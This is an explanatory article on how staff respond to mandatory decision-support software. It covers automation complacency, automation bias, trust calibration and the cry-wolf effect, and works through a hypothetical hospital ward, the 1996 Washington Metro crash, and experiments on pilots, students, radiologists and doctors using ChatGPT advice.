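# Mandatory AI tools that staff do not trust: complacency, hidden checking and duplicate work

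## What do complacency, distrust and mandatory use mean?

Decision support is software that raises alerts, computes scores or makes recommendations while a person formally makes the decision. Nurses, fraud analysts, welfare caseworkers and many others use it, often because their employer requires it, whatever they think of its quality. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, describe two opposite errors, which are accepting wrong output without checking it and disregarding correct output. Where use is compulsory, both can happen in the same workplace, and staff may also check the output unofficially or duplicate work. Much of the vocabulary comes from cockpits and control rooms, where operators could often switch the automation off, so it needs some care when applied to people who cannot.

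### A ward with three nurses

In a hypothetical hospital ward with thirty beds, software reads each patient's vital signs and laboratory results and raises an alert when it rates the patient likely to deteriorate within hours. Two in every ten alerts concern a patient who is getting worse, and the software misses some other patients who are. The nurses know about both kinds of error. The hospital still requires them to answer every alert. The patient's record stays locked until a nurse clicks either "escalate", which pages a doctor, or "no action", which opens a menu of reasons.

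Ruth clicks "no action" and picks the first reason on the menu, usually without going to the bed. Colin clicks "escalate" every time. Agnes goes to see the patient, writes what she finds on a sheet of paper, and then answers the alert. By the end of a shift, she has a ranked list on that sheet of the patients who worry her, including some the software never flagged. The hospital's monthly figures show that all three nurses answered 100 per cent of their alerts.

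### Complacency, automation bias and the two errors

Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less than its reliability warrants, and so missing its failures. Suppose a patient's sensor has slipped off and the software has kept scoring the last good readings for two hours. A glance at the bedside monitor would show that the numbers are frozen. A nurse who doesn't look because the system has run smoothly all week is complacent.

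Automation bias occurs when a person uses a system's output instead of seeking and weighing information themselves, so it has more to do with deciding than with watching. Colin shows this bias if he reads a low risk score for a breathless patient and skips the examination he would otherwise have done. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts, describes the bias as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. The evidence it cites from aviation and monitoring tasks covers two kinds of error. An omission error is a failure to act because the system gave no warning. For example, a nurse sees the patient in bed 9 grow grey and confused but does nothing because no alert appears. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation although contrary evidence was available. For example, someone mistypes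 a blood pressure for bed 4, the alert goes off, and Colin pages the doctor even though the patient is sitting up eating lunch and his chart shows a normal second reading.

Not every bad outcome involving an automated tool meets these definitions. If Colin had no access to evidence that the alert was wrong, following it was not a commission error. If an emergency next door kept the nurse from reaching bed 9, the patient suffered mainly because of short staffing, not automation.

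When Ruth dismisses one of the two in ten alerts that are right, that is disuse, which means neglecting automation that would have helped. A manager might well call her habit complacency, but a complacent person fails to watch a system she believes is working, and Ruth thinks the alerts are mostly noise.

### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Disuse is one of four categories that Parasuraman and Riley, of the Catholic University of America and the Honeywell Technology Center, set out in *Humans and Automation* (1997), and later researchers still use the scheme. Misuse means overreliance on automation, which can lead to failures of monitoring or biased decisions, even if nobody breaks a rule. Abuse is what designers and managers do to operators when they automate functions "without due regard for the consequences for human performance".

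The remaining category, use, is narrower than the everyday word. Parasuraman and Riley define it as the *voluntary* activation or disengagement of automation by its operators. By that definition, none of the three nurses uses the alert system, because they cannot turn it off or leave its alerts unanswered.

Abuse is the nearest category for mandatory use, since a mandate is a decision by management or by whoever designed the software. Parasuraman and Riley held that abuse tends to make the operator's role a by-product of the automation, and that it can promote both misuse and disuse. This seems to be happening on the ward. The hospital has set the software to alert on the slightest sign, so as to miss few patients, but has allotted no time for answering the alerts. The nurses are left to clear a queue, and the two quick ways to do that are to escalate everything or dismiss everything. Colin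 does one and Ruth the other, both as a result of the same management decision.

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes another route to misuse. It argues that organisations can foster overreliance by treating AI systems as authoritative, because this signals to staff that oversight is impossible or unnecessary. A mandate can easily send that signal, even if the managers who issued it did not intend to.

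However, a mandate need not be abuse. A hospital could require nurses to answer every alert with full regard for human performance if it had measured its false alarms, staffed the ward for the extra visits and given nurses a way to report errors. It might have a good reason for the mandate if the nurses had rejected a sound tool without trying it.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is behaviour

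*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude of counting on an agent, whether a person or a machine, to further one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and one stands to lose if the agent fails. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output. Lee and See distinguish the two using a four-step chain from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Beliefs feed an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. For example, Ruth believes that eight in ten alerts are false, so she has little trust in the software, intends to ignore it, and clicks "no action".

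Calibration is the match between a person's trust in, or reliance on, automation and what the automation can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capabilities is overtrust. Calibrated trust in the ward's software means treating an alert as a reason to go and look, which is roughly what Agnes does, rather than obeying two alerts in ten at random.

Lee and See use "distrust" only for trust that falls short of what the system deserves. In ordinary speech the word also covers a justified low opinion of a system, and most staff who say they distrust a tool would claim that their opinion is justified. "Unfounded distrust" is the clearer name for the narrower case. Managers should respond differently to the two cases, since staff with unfounded distrust need better information about the tool, while staff with good reason for their low opinion need the tool improved or replaced.

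Calibration can also be good on average and poor in detail, so Lee and See add two further measures:

- **Resolution** is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. If an update raised the ward's hit rate from two in ten to six in ten and Ruth's opinion barely moved, her trust would have poor resolution.
- **Specificity** is how far trust attaches to particular functions or moments. Agnes may have learned that the software does well with infections and badly with patients just back from surgery, or that its scores go stale at night when no new laboratory results come in.

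A nurse who has only one opinion of "the system" as a whole cannot make either of Agnes's distinctions. She will be wrong about some patients even if her overall estimate is exactly right.

### Why a mandate separates the two

*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a paper on decision support in industrial tasks, notes that researchers commonly treat reliance as a consequence of trust. Lee and See were more careful, saying that trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it. Their examples, though, are all of trust without reliance, as when an operator trusts the automation and means to engage it but has no time, or finds that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. A mandate can produce reliance without trust. If Colin escalates every alert because his manager queries every dismissal, he relies on software he may not trust at all.

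The standard accounts of overreliance fit Colin badly. In Lee and See, people who misuse automation violate its critical assumptions inadvertently. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* describes overreliance as typically unintentional and arising from misaligned trust or expectations. Colin may know exactly how often the alerts are wrong and page the doctor anyway. The consequences for his patients and the doctor are the same as if he had been fooled, but teaching him the software's error rate would change nothing, because he already knows it.

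When staff have to use a tool, their behaviour is also poor evidence of their attitude to it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) treats trust as the user's subjective perception and reliance as observable behaviour, and cautions that a record of agreement does not show whether the person relied on the system or reached the same answer independently. For example, Agnes examines a patient, decides from her own findings to call the doctor, and clicks "escalate". The log records that she followed the alert. Asking people directly is a partial remedy. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* measures "intended reliance", a person's stated willingness to rely on the system in later tasks, separately from what the person goes on to do. On a ward where the tool is mandatory, nurses' answers could differ a great deal from the log, provided they felt free to answer honestly.

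A fatal accident on the Washington subway shows the separation in a real workplace. The automation there drove the trains rather than advising staff, but the controllers who supervised it were in a position much like the nurses'. The facts come from the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision of Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Train T-111 with Standing Train* (1996). For years the transit authority had its operators drive manually above ground in bad weather, and from 1988 it also scheduled weekly manual driving to keep them in practice. It ended both in November 1995. After that, controllers could authorise manual driving only in an emergency. The official in charge of rail transportation regarded automatic operation as the safest mode because it kept all the fail-safe systems active. Before the change, his department had tried it in bad weather, in what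 he called a "limited, undocumented type of thing".

On the snowy evening of 6 January 1996, trains began to slide past station platforms. One controller told investigators that he had asked his superintendent several times to let operators switch to manual, and that the superintendent refused each time. The superintendent did not recall the requests but said he would have refused them. A second controller heard the operator of train T-111 report a speed of 75 miles per hour on the way to the last station on the line. Concerned, he asked whether the speed had come down. The operator's reply, "35/35", reassured him that the automatic system was slowing the train properly. He said he did not feel that he had an emergency in which he could overrule the system and "put my job on the line". The train was still going more than 50 miles per hour. It ran through the station and struck a standing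 train, and T-111's operator died.

Both controllers left the trains in automatic mode, though one wanted them driven manually. The other's account mixes some trust in the system with fear for his job, and an operating log couldn't show how much each mattered. The NTSB's finding of probable cause cited management's failure to understand the system's incompatibilities before making automatic operation standard in all weathers, and its failure to let controllers use their own experience and judgement. The NTSB also faulted the authority for not preventing staff from placing standby trains on the track of incoming ones. The first two failures are close to what Parasuraman and Riley called abuse a year later.

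### Four kinds of compulsion

"Mandatory use" can refer to quite different demands. These may come from a written rule, a target or the design of the software itself, as with the ward's locked patient record.

| What staff must do | An instance on the ward | What the nurse may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Open the tool | Have the risk screen open at every handover | Ignore everything on it |
| Meet a usage quota | Log forty risk reviews a month | Choose the patients, including those for whom the score makes no difference |
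| Respond to the output | Answer each alert and give a reason | Disagree, and leave a record of it |
| Follow the output | Page a doctor for every alert | Depart from it only in listed exceptions |

Some firms now set quotas for using AI assistants. A quota counts how often staff use a tool, whatever their reason, so it encourages token use, which means using the tool only to meet the requirement. For example, a nurse who is six AI reviews short of a monthly quota on the last day of the month can run them on patients who are about to go home.

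Nurses on the invented ward have a duty to respond. Formally, they can still use their own judgement and enter an override, which is a recorded decision that departs from the system's recommendation. In practice, the duty to respond can become a duty to follow the recommendation. If "escalate" takes one click and "no action" takes four, or if only dismissals are discussed at the monthly meeting, most of the pressure is to escalate. The subway had the same problem with a stricter rule. The rule allowed an exception for emergencies, but this was little use to a controller who thought he might lose his job for invoking it.

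Even a duty to follow the tool can be stronger or weaker. If the rule is that a doctor must come to every alert, the nurse can still call one when there is no alert. A stricter rule that doctors come only after an alert would remove that option, and so require an omission error whenever the tool missed a patient who needed a doctor.

### Names for what Agnes does

Agnes's sheet of paper records two activities. When she goes to the bedside to check whether an alert is right, she is doing shadow verification, which means checking the tool's output in ways that the official process neither records nor allots time for. When she ranks all her patients by her own judgement, regardless of alerts, she is running a parallel workflow, a human process maintained alongside the official automated one. If the hospital removed the software, the checking would stop but the ranking would continue.

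Both names are descriptive labels, not established scientific terms. Researchers have mostly studied the behaviour as workarounds (departures from the official procedure to get the work done), double documentation (entering the same information in two places) and invisible work (labour that an organisation depends on but does not count). None of these terms implies that anyone distrusts a tool. A nurse may keep a paper list because the nearest terminal is at the far end of the corridor, or because she kept one for twenty years before the software arrived. Counting paper lists therefore does not measure distrust; researchers also need to ask nurses why they keep them.

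## Why do people miss the errors of a system they know to be imperfect?

A nurse who knows that the alert software makes mistakes may still miss them. Experiments going back more than thirty years suggest that this knowledge protects people much less than it should. In many of the experiments below, the researchers told participants beforehand that the automation could fail, and in some they added that the other instruments were always right. Many participants missed the failures anyway. Most of them had not looked at the readings that would have exposed the error, but a few had looked at all of them and still followed the automation.

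### Attention that goes to other work

Much of the later research on complacency builds on an experiment in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people flew a flight simulation on a personal computer in four thirty-minute sessions. They steered to stay on a target and managed the fuel by hand, while also monitoring a system display where an automated routine was supposed to detect malfunctions. The routine missed some, and participants had to catch those themselves.

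The automated routine detected a constant 88 per cent of malfunctions (14 of every 16) for some participants and a constant 56 per cent (9 of every 16) for others. For the rest, its detection rate switched between a high and a low level every ten minutes. Participants detected about 33 per cent of the malfunctions the routine missed when its rate was constant, and about 82 per cent when its rate varied. The gap appeared after about twenty minutes. But when monitoring was the only task, participants caught nearly every failure, whether or not the rate was constant.

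The single-task result shows that the display was readable enough for participants to catch failures. They missed failures when two other jobs needed their hands and eyes and the display seemed to be taken care of. On this account, complacency depends mostly on where people direct their attention. Changing reliability probably helped because participants kept encountering periods of poor reliability and never got into the habit of seldom looking. The nurse with the slipped sensor is in a similar position. If she had one patient and nothing else to do, she would very likely notice that the numbers had stopped changing.

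Surprisingly, the group whose automation caught only 56 per cent of malfunctions did not stay alert. May and colleagues, also in 1993, again found that low reliability did not prevent complacency. In 2004, Bagheri and Jamieson did find a reduction in complacency, so the results are mixed. Still, an employer cannot count on an unreliable tool to keep its users alert.

Experienced professionals also become complacent, as pilots and air traffic controllers have in simulations. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) concluded that complacency occurs in novices and experts alike when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, and that simple practice does not overcome it. This is a problem for employers, who often buy decision support so that staff can get on with other tasks.

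### Following an instruction that the gauges contradict

People sometimes carry out a wrong instruction even when the evidence against it is on the same panel, which is perhaps harder to explain than missing a silent failure. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied this in *Automation Bias* (1998), in which airline pilots used to computerised cockpits flew simulated flights where the automation sometimes failed. Aviation Today's trade press account, *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), describes trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Before the flight, the researchers reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. When the alerting system then reported a fire that did not exist, virtually all the pilots shut the engine down. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone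 was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

The pilots' own answers rule out the defence that shutting down a possibly burning engine was simply prudent. A better defence is that people in a simulator expect emergencies and know that nobody will die, so the pilots may have been readier to act than they would be in the air. This trial also had no matching group without the automated message. However, Aviation Today reports a separate study in which 75 per cent of crews with automatic sensing shut down an engine, compared with 25 per cent of pilots with paper checklists.

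Skitka, Mosier and Burdick included a proper comparison group in a 1999 experiment, which Skitka describes in detail in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. Eighty students did a simplified flying task that involved tracking a target, watching gauges and pressing a button when their aircraft passed points on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers told these students that the aid could miss events and give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and the map were always accurate. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

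| Average result per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the six events the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 (65%) | No instructions given |
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid got right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

On the same six events, students with the aid missed more than ten times as many as students without it. Only one student with the aid resisted every wrong instruction, and 23 per cent followed all six. But the aid improved overall performance by about five percentage points, so on these numbers a manager who looked only at the total would be right to want everyone to use it. The remaining errors, however, cluster where the aid is wrong, which makes the person a poor backup when the aid fails.

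The attention account fits one result less well. If the aid had freed attention for other work, the students who had it should have tracked the target better, but they did not, and they found the task just as difficult. The explanations Skitka gave Aviation Today include a preference for least effort and a tendency to slacken when sharing a job, even with a computer. Correlations in the NASA report lend the second explanation some support. Students who said that the aid let them off-load responsibility followed more wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66), which is one reason researchers later ran experiments on accountability.

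### Telling people to check

Skitka tried ordering people to verify, with another 144 students, some working in pairs. In training, one group learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges, and a second that they had to. A third group was also told to check, and heard an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of all the students also saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction.

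Neither the order to verify nor the word on the screen had a significant effect by itself. Students who heard the explanation did better, following an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training, but they still accepted more than two in five. No form of training changed the number of omissions. Many employers add a line about professional judgement to the bottom of a screen, which is little more than the "Verify" condition provided.

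An order to check may fail because people still do not look. Skitka concluded that the students in the flying task had probably failed to look at the gauges, rather than looked and then discounted them because the computer seemed more authoritative. The evidence came from a separate test that showed people the conflict directly. Seventy students imagined flying a twin-engine aircraft with one engine failing. The computer blamed one engine and the gauges blamed the other. Each student made 18 choices, with different stated reliabilities for the computer and the gauges. On average they showed no preference for the computer and mostly went with whichever source was more reliable. Another 69 students, given a story about a car that might be overheating, also showed no overall preference.

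This is reasonable evidence that people have no general prejudice in favour of computers, but weaker evidence about what happened in the flying task, because choosing between two percentages on paper is much easier than reading gauges while steering. To settle the matter, researchers needed a record of what people had looked at.

### When is a missed failure complacency?

Researchers also needed such a record to answer an objection in Moray and Inagaki's *Attention and Complacency* (2000). A person who monitors many things cannot watch them all at once, so they should look only rarely at one that rarely fails, and will miss some of its failures even with the best possible schedule. A missed failure therefore does not prove complacency. To prove it, a researcher has to work out how often an ideal monitor would have looked and show that the person looked less often.

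Suppose a nurse has ten patients, and comparing one patient's bedside monitor with the software takes three minutes. Checking all ten every hour would take half her time, so she checks them every four hours instead, which takes an eighth. A sensor slips off, and the software scores frozen readings for two hours before the fault corrects itself. Because the fault lasts half as long as the gap between her checks, she has a 50 per cent chance of catching it. If sensors slip off only a few times a year, this may well be the best schedule she could choose, even though she will miss half of these faults. An inquiry into one of the missed faults will probably call her complacent.

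The objection applies to the 1993 experiment, which counted missed failures without establishing how often participants should have looked. It is weaker for the participants whose automation missed more than four in ten malfunctions, since looking rarely is unlikely to have been their best policy. It also doesn't explain the students' results in the 1999 experiment very well. Students without the aid caught 97 per cent of the same events while doing the same other tasks, so there was evidently enough time to look.

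Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology replied by measuring the checking itself. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), used a simulation of a spacecraft's life support system. When something went wrong, an automated aid announced the fault, gave a diagnosis and recommended actions. The operator could check the diagnosis against tank levels, gas flows and graphs, but each reading stayed hidden until the operator clicked on it, and then appeared for ten seconds. The log therefore showed what each person had opened. For every diagnosis, the researchers listed the readings needed to confirm it. The verification score is the share of those readings that the person opened before ordering the repair:

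verification score = necessary readings opened ÷ necessary readings

Checking is scored from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), so someone who opens two of the four readings needed scores 0.5.

All 23 engineering students in the analysis had been warned that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. They opened about 60 per cent of the necessary readings. On the last fault the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74 per cent of the students accepted it. Those who caught the error had averaged 0.89 for checking on the first nine faults, when the aid was working properly, while those who accepted it had averaged 0.49. The students who missed the error had been checking less all along, so their mistake was not just bad luck.

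This reply is good but incomplete. The score compares people with full verification, which may not be the best amount. In the simulation the two were probably close. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) notes that two to four readings were enough to verify most diagnoses in a later version of the task, so full checking took only a few clicks. On a ward it can take a walk to the bedside, and in a welfare office an hour with a case file. A low score in those settings might only show that someone was busy, so anyone who calls staff complacent still has to show that they had time to check.

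### Training with real failures

The Berlin group also tested whether people check more once they have seen the automation fail. In an earlier experiment described by Bahner and colleagues, some trainees saw the aid give wrong diagnoses during practice, while others were only told that it might make mistakes. The first group checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not look for faults more when the aid reported none.

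The 2008 experiment used the opposite kind of failure in training. For half of the students, the aid failed to announce two of the ten faults, and the researchers gave feedback to make sure they noticed. The first time the aid missed a fault in the test, 80 per cent of the students who had only heard a warning missed it too, against 18 per cent of those who had experienced misses in training. At the second missed fault, the difference had nearly disappeared (22 against 18 per cent), presumably because the warned students had by then experienced a miss themselves. But the training made no difference to how many students accepted the wrong diagnosis.

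With only about ten students in each group, the exact percentages are imprecise, but the difference at the first missed fault is too large to be due to chance. The students had learned to doubt one function of the aid without doubting the other. Lee and See would call this high specificity, which is desirable in itself. But it also means that trainers need to provide separate practice for each kind of failure, because nurses who have seen many false alerts may still not look for a patient the software never flagged.

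*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) reports a later, larger experiment with 88 students. Half of them saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. The aid then gave 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one. Of the students who had seen no earlier failure, 20.4 per cent accepted this wrong diagnosis, compared with 4.5 per cent of those who had. The number of correct diagnoses before it made no significant difference.

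These results appear to conflict with the 2010 review, which concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The evidence mostly supports the review on instructions. Its conclusion about training is fair if "prevent" means "eliminate", but a fall from about one in five to one in twenty would matter a great deal in a hospital. It's less clear how long the effect lasts. The longest sessions ran for two hours, which is too short to show how a nurse will behave after a year of night shifts. Staff who work with a poor tool already see real failures, but often without the prompt feedback that the students got. If the software misses a patient who gets worse on the next shift, the nurse who could have learned from the miss may never hear about it.

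### Looking without seeing

The click records also showed that Skitka's explanation, that people fail to look, is incomplete. In the 2008 experiment, about 20 per cent of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading needed to refute it. In the 2010 experiment, five of the eleven who accepted it had opened them all.

Reichenbach and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as each student had decided, and asked what the readings had shown. Four of those five students could not report them correctly. Three said the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level when it had been much lower. The fourth could not recall a critical relation between two readings, although the log showed that he had opened both. Only one of the eleven students knew about all the contrary evidence and followed the aid anyway, and he could not give a clear reason. Of the 77 students who caught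 the error, all but four could recall what they had checked.

So people can check information without taking it in, which the researchers call "looking but not seeing". The numbers are tiny, and some students may have seen the reading properly and then misremembered it to fit the decision they had just made. Even so, the finding is a problem for any employer that treats a record of checking as proof that staff thought about what they saw. A log can show that a nurse opened the chart for 20 seconds, but not whether she would have noticed a second blood pressure reading that contradicted the first.

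In some settings, people do seem to deliberately discount contrary evidence. Manzey and colleagues summarise a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder on ice forming in flight, in which pilots followed wrong advice even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. They did worse than pilots with no aid. The harm was greater when the aid recommended an action than when it only described the icing, perhaps because a recommendation leaves less for the pilot to work out.

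### How distrust and acceptance go together

This can happen even when people do not think highly of the automation. The students in the 1999 experiment underrated their aid. They estimated that it announced about 81 per cent of events, when it announced 94 per cent, and that about 18 per cent of its instructions were wrong, when about 6 per cent were. This was distrust by Lee and See's definition, yet the students followed 65 per cent of the wrong instructions.

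Suppose a student believes that the aid is right 82 per cent of the time and has not looked at the gauges. Following each instruction is still more likely to be right than ignoring it, so a person can believe that nearly one instruction in five is wrong and still follow all of them. Distrust changes the decision only if it makes the person check the gauges, which people tend to skip when they have other work to do.

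(The same reasoning points the other way if a tool is usually wrong. With two correct alerts in ten, a nurse who doesn't look, and who thinks only about being right as often as possible, will dismiss them all. That is what Ruth does.)

The measured link between trust and checking is correspondingly weak. In Skitka's data, the correlations between how many failures students thought the aid had made and how many errors they made themselves ranged from −0.28 to −0.44. Even the strongest accounts for less than a fifth of the variation. The direction is also in some doubt, because the table of correlations shows that students who suspected more failures made fewer errors, but according to the text beside it, those who thought the aid most reliable were the least likely to err. The table is probably the better guide, since it gives the figures.

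Trust and checking also changed at different speeds in the Berlin simulation. A single early failure caused trust to drop sharply, and it took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Checking did not fall as trust recovered. Students who had seen the failure opened about 97 per cent of the necessary readings throughout the session, against 92 per cent for those who had not. An employer who surveyed their trust at the end might have wrongly concluded that they had gone back to checking less.

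Doctors' remarks about chatbots show a similar mixture. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a 2026 interview study with trainees in general practice in Germany, reports that most had encountered false or invented information. One trainee said of an AI answer, "I would never simply adopt it or rely on it." Three others admitted that an answer had once come close to swaying them strongly. The first trainee no doubt meant it, but the pilots who shut down a healthy engine would also have said that they would never simply rely on a fire warning.

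### Professionals given wrong advice by AI

Radiology provided some of the early medical evidence. In 2004, Alberdi and colleagues found that people reading mammograms did worse on cancers that the software had failed to mark. That result is now mainly of historical interest, because software at the time did little more than mark suspicious spots on an X-ray.

A more recent experiment by Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion* reports that when the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. For very experienced readers it fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent, so even they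 got more than half of these cases wrong. There was no real AI product, and the researchers chose the errors, so these figures can't predict error rates in a working clinic. They do show how strongly a plausible suggestion can sway specialists against the evidence in the image.

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, give advice as fluent text. The trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, which ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025, tested whether training protects doctors from being misled by such advice. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six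 recommendations. About 70 per cent of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

Three doctors scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9 per cent and the group with planted errors 73.3 per cent, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5 per cent of cases in the error-free group and 76.1 per cent in the other. These averages include three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the 14-point difference came entirely from the other three cases, the difference in those cases was about 28 points.

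The trial had no group without AI, so the gap may be partly due to good advice helping one group and not only to bad advice misleading the other. A simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals did measure unaided performance. According to the 2026 review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, while wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were unaided. So at least some of the harm in such studies comes from people giving up correct answers they would otherwise have reached. The same review reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify, as we would expect from the attention account. Many people suspect that fluent prose makes things worse, but *Augmentation or erosion* found no study that had tested this directly.

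In a follow-up study, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained doctors recommendations from the newer ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light showing how accurate three other language models rated the advice. This group scored 7.6 points higher, though the plausible range is 1.4 to 13.9. Because the same doctors saw both cues, the trial cannot separate their effects. The traffic light seems the more likely cause, because it showed doctors *which* advice to doubt, and all of them had already taken a course on doubting AI advice in general. However, the light is also automated, and nobody yet knows what doctors do when it is green and the advice is wrong.

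Some evidence from real clinics points the other way. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, compared the notes of doctors whose patients had used a chatbot before the consultation with those of doctors whose patients had not. A classifier could tell the two sets apart barely better than chance, and they did not differ significantly in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. The doctors were evidently not copying the chatbot's output wholesale. But the researchers had not planted any errors, and if the chatbot mostly agreed with what the doctors would have written anyway, the notes would have looked the same whether or not the doctors had checked its output.

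## How do errors and false alarms turn into distrust?

Ruth dismisses the ward's alerts because most of them turn out to be false. The vendor could still truthfully advertise the software as 90 per cent accurate, because only a few patients are deteriorating at any one time and false alarms about the many stable patients can outnumber the correct alerts.

### How an accurate system can raise mostly false alerts

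Suppose the hospital runs the software on 1,000 patients, 20 of whom are deteriorating. The software flags 80 per cent of the deteriorating patients (its sensitivity) and leaves 90 per cent of the stable patients unflagged (its specificity).

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deteriorating | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Stable | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

The software classifies 898 of the 1,000 patients correctly (16 + 882), so the advertisement is honest. But what the nurses have to answer is the alerts, and only 16 of those are right:

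positive predictive value = true alerts ÷ all alerts = 16 ÷ 114 ≈ 14%

Accuracy is a poor guide here. Software that never raised an alert would classify 980 patients correctly, and so beat this one.

If the software caught all 20 deteriorating patients, the positive predictive value would rise only to 17 per cent. Cutting false alarms helps more. With a specificity of 98 per cent, false alerts would fall from 98 to about 20 and the positive predictive value would be about 45 per cent, though more than half of the alerts would still be false. The result also depends on how many patients are deteriorating. If 30 in 1,000 were, the original software would be right in about two alerts out of ten, which is what Ruth sees on her ward.

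Parasuraman and Riley named false alarms as a common cause of disuse. They argued that these often arise because designers ignore the base rate (the share of cases in which the problem is present) when deciding how many false alarms to accept to avoid misses.

### Answering alerts and relying on silence

Nurses also have to decide what to do about patients without an alert. In the table, 882 of these 886 patients (99.5 per cent) are stable, so a nurse could sensibly doubt every alert and still be somewhat reassured when there is none. However, four of the 20 deteriorating patients have no alert.

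Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, distinguish compliance, the tendency to do what an alert calls for, from reliance, the tendency to hold back as long as there is no alert. This sense of reliance is narrower than the usual one. Meyer had argued in 2004 that a rational person's compliance should depend only on how often alerts are right, and their reliance only on how often silence is right. False alarms would then make people less willing to answer alerts, misses would make them watch patients who have no alert more closely, and neither error would affect the other response.

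Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students, who used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while monitoring a gauge that took mental arithmetic to read. The gauge left its safe range in 40 of 80 trials, and students had to press a key when they noticed each failure. One group had no aid, and another had a perfect one. A third group's aid announced all 40 failures but also raised 32 false alarms. A fourth group's aid raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told students which kind of error to expect.

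The misses had roughly the effect Meyer predicted. Students with the miss-prone aid followed every alert, but they also watched the gauge themselves and caught 95 per cent of the failures the aid missed. They tracked less accurately, with an average error of 182, compared with roughly 100 to 130 for students with a perfect aid or none.

False alarms did more damage. The aid that raised them never missed a failure, so students could safely have ignored the gauge when the aid was silent. Yet these students had the largest tracking error, 243, and they also tracked poorly in trials with no failure and no alert, presumably because they kept looking at the gauge. They detected failures less well than students with no aid. With about eight students per group, the difference in tracking between the two faulty aids could be due to chance, but the difference between the false-alarm-prone aid and the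 perfect one is too large for that.

The students may have formed a single opinion of the aid as a whole, which Lee and See call low specificity. A more charitable explanation is that they were preparing for the next alert. Almost half of the alerts were false (32 of 72) and the gauge was slow to read, so watching the gauge between alerts let a student judge the next one sooner. Either way, the false alarms took up their attention even when the aid was silent.

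Designers should not necessarily prefer misses to false alarms. In Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), a system with four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on a second task, whereas miss-prone systems appeared to do harm. The aids that did harm in the 2006 experiment were right in only 60 per cent of trials, which may be too low for any mix of errors to work well.

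### How strong is the cry-wolf effect?

People who have heard many false alarms may respond to later ones slowly or not at all. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, and laboratory experiments have found it repeatedly. But it is not inevitable, even in the laboratory. In one experiment, students in the false-alarm group still acted on 93 per cent of the true alerts and only 35 per cent of the false ones, because they could use a gauge to tell them apart.

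*Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined whether false alerts make controllers leave true ones unanswered or respond to them more slowly in real work. The study used radar tracks around 497 alerts that warned controllers of a possible conflict between aircraft. Of these, 47 per cent were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not leave more true alerts unanswered or respond to them more slowly, and aircraft there did not lose their required separation more often. Controllers had often acted before the alert came.

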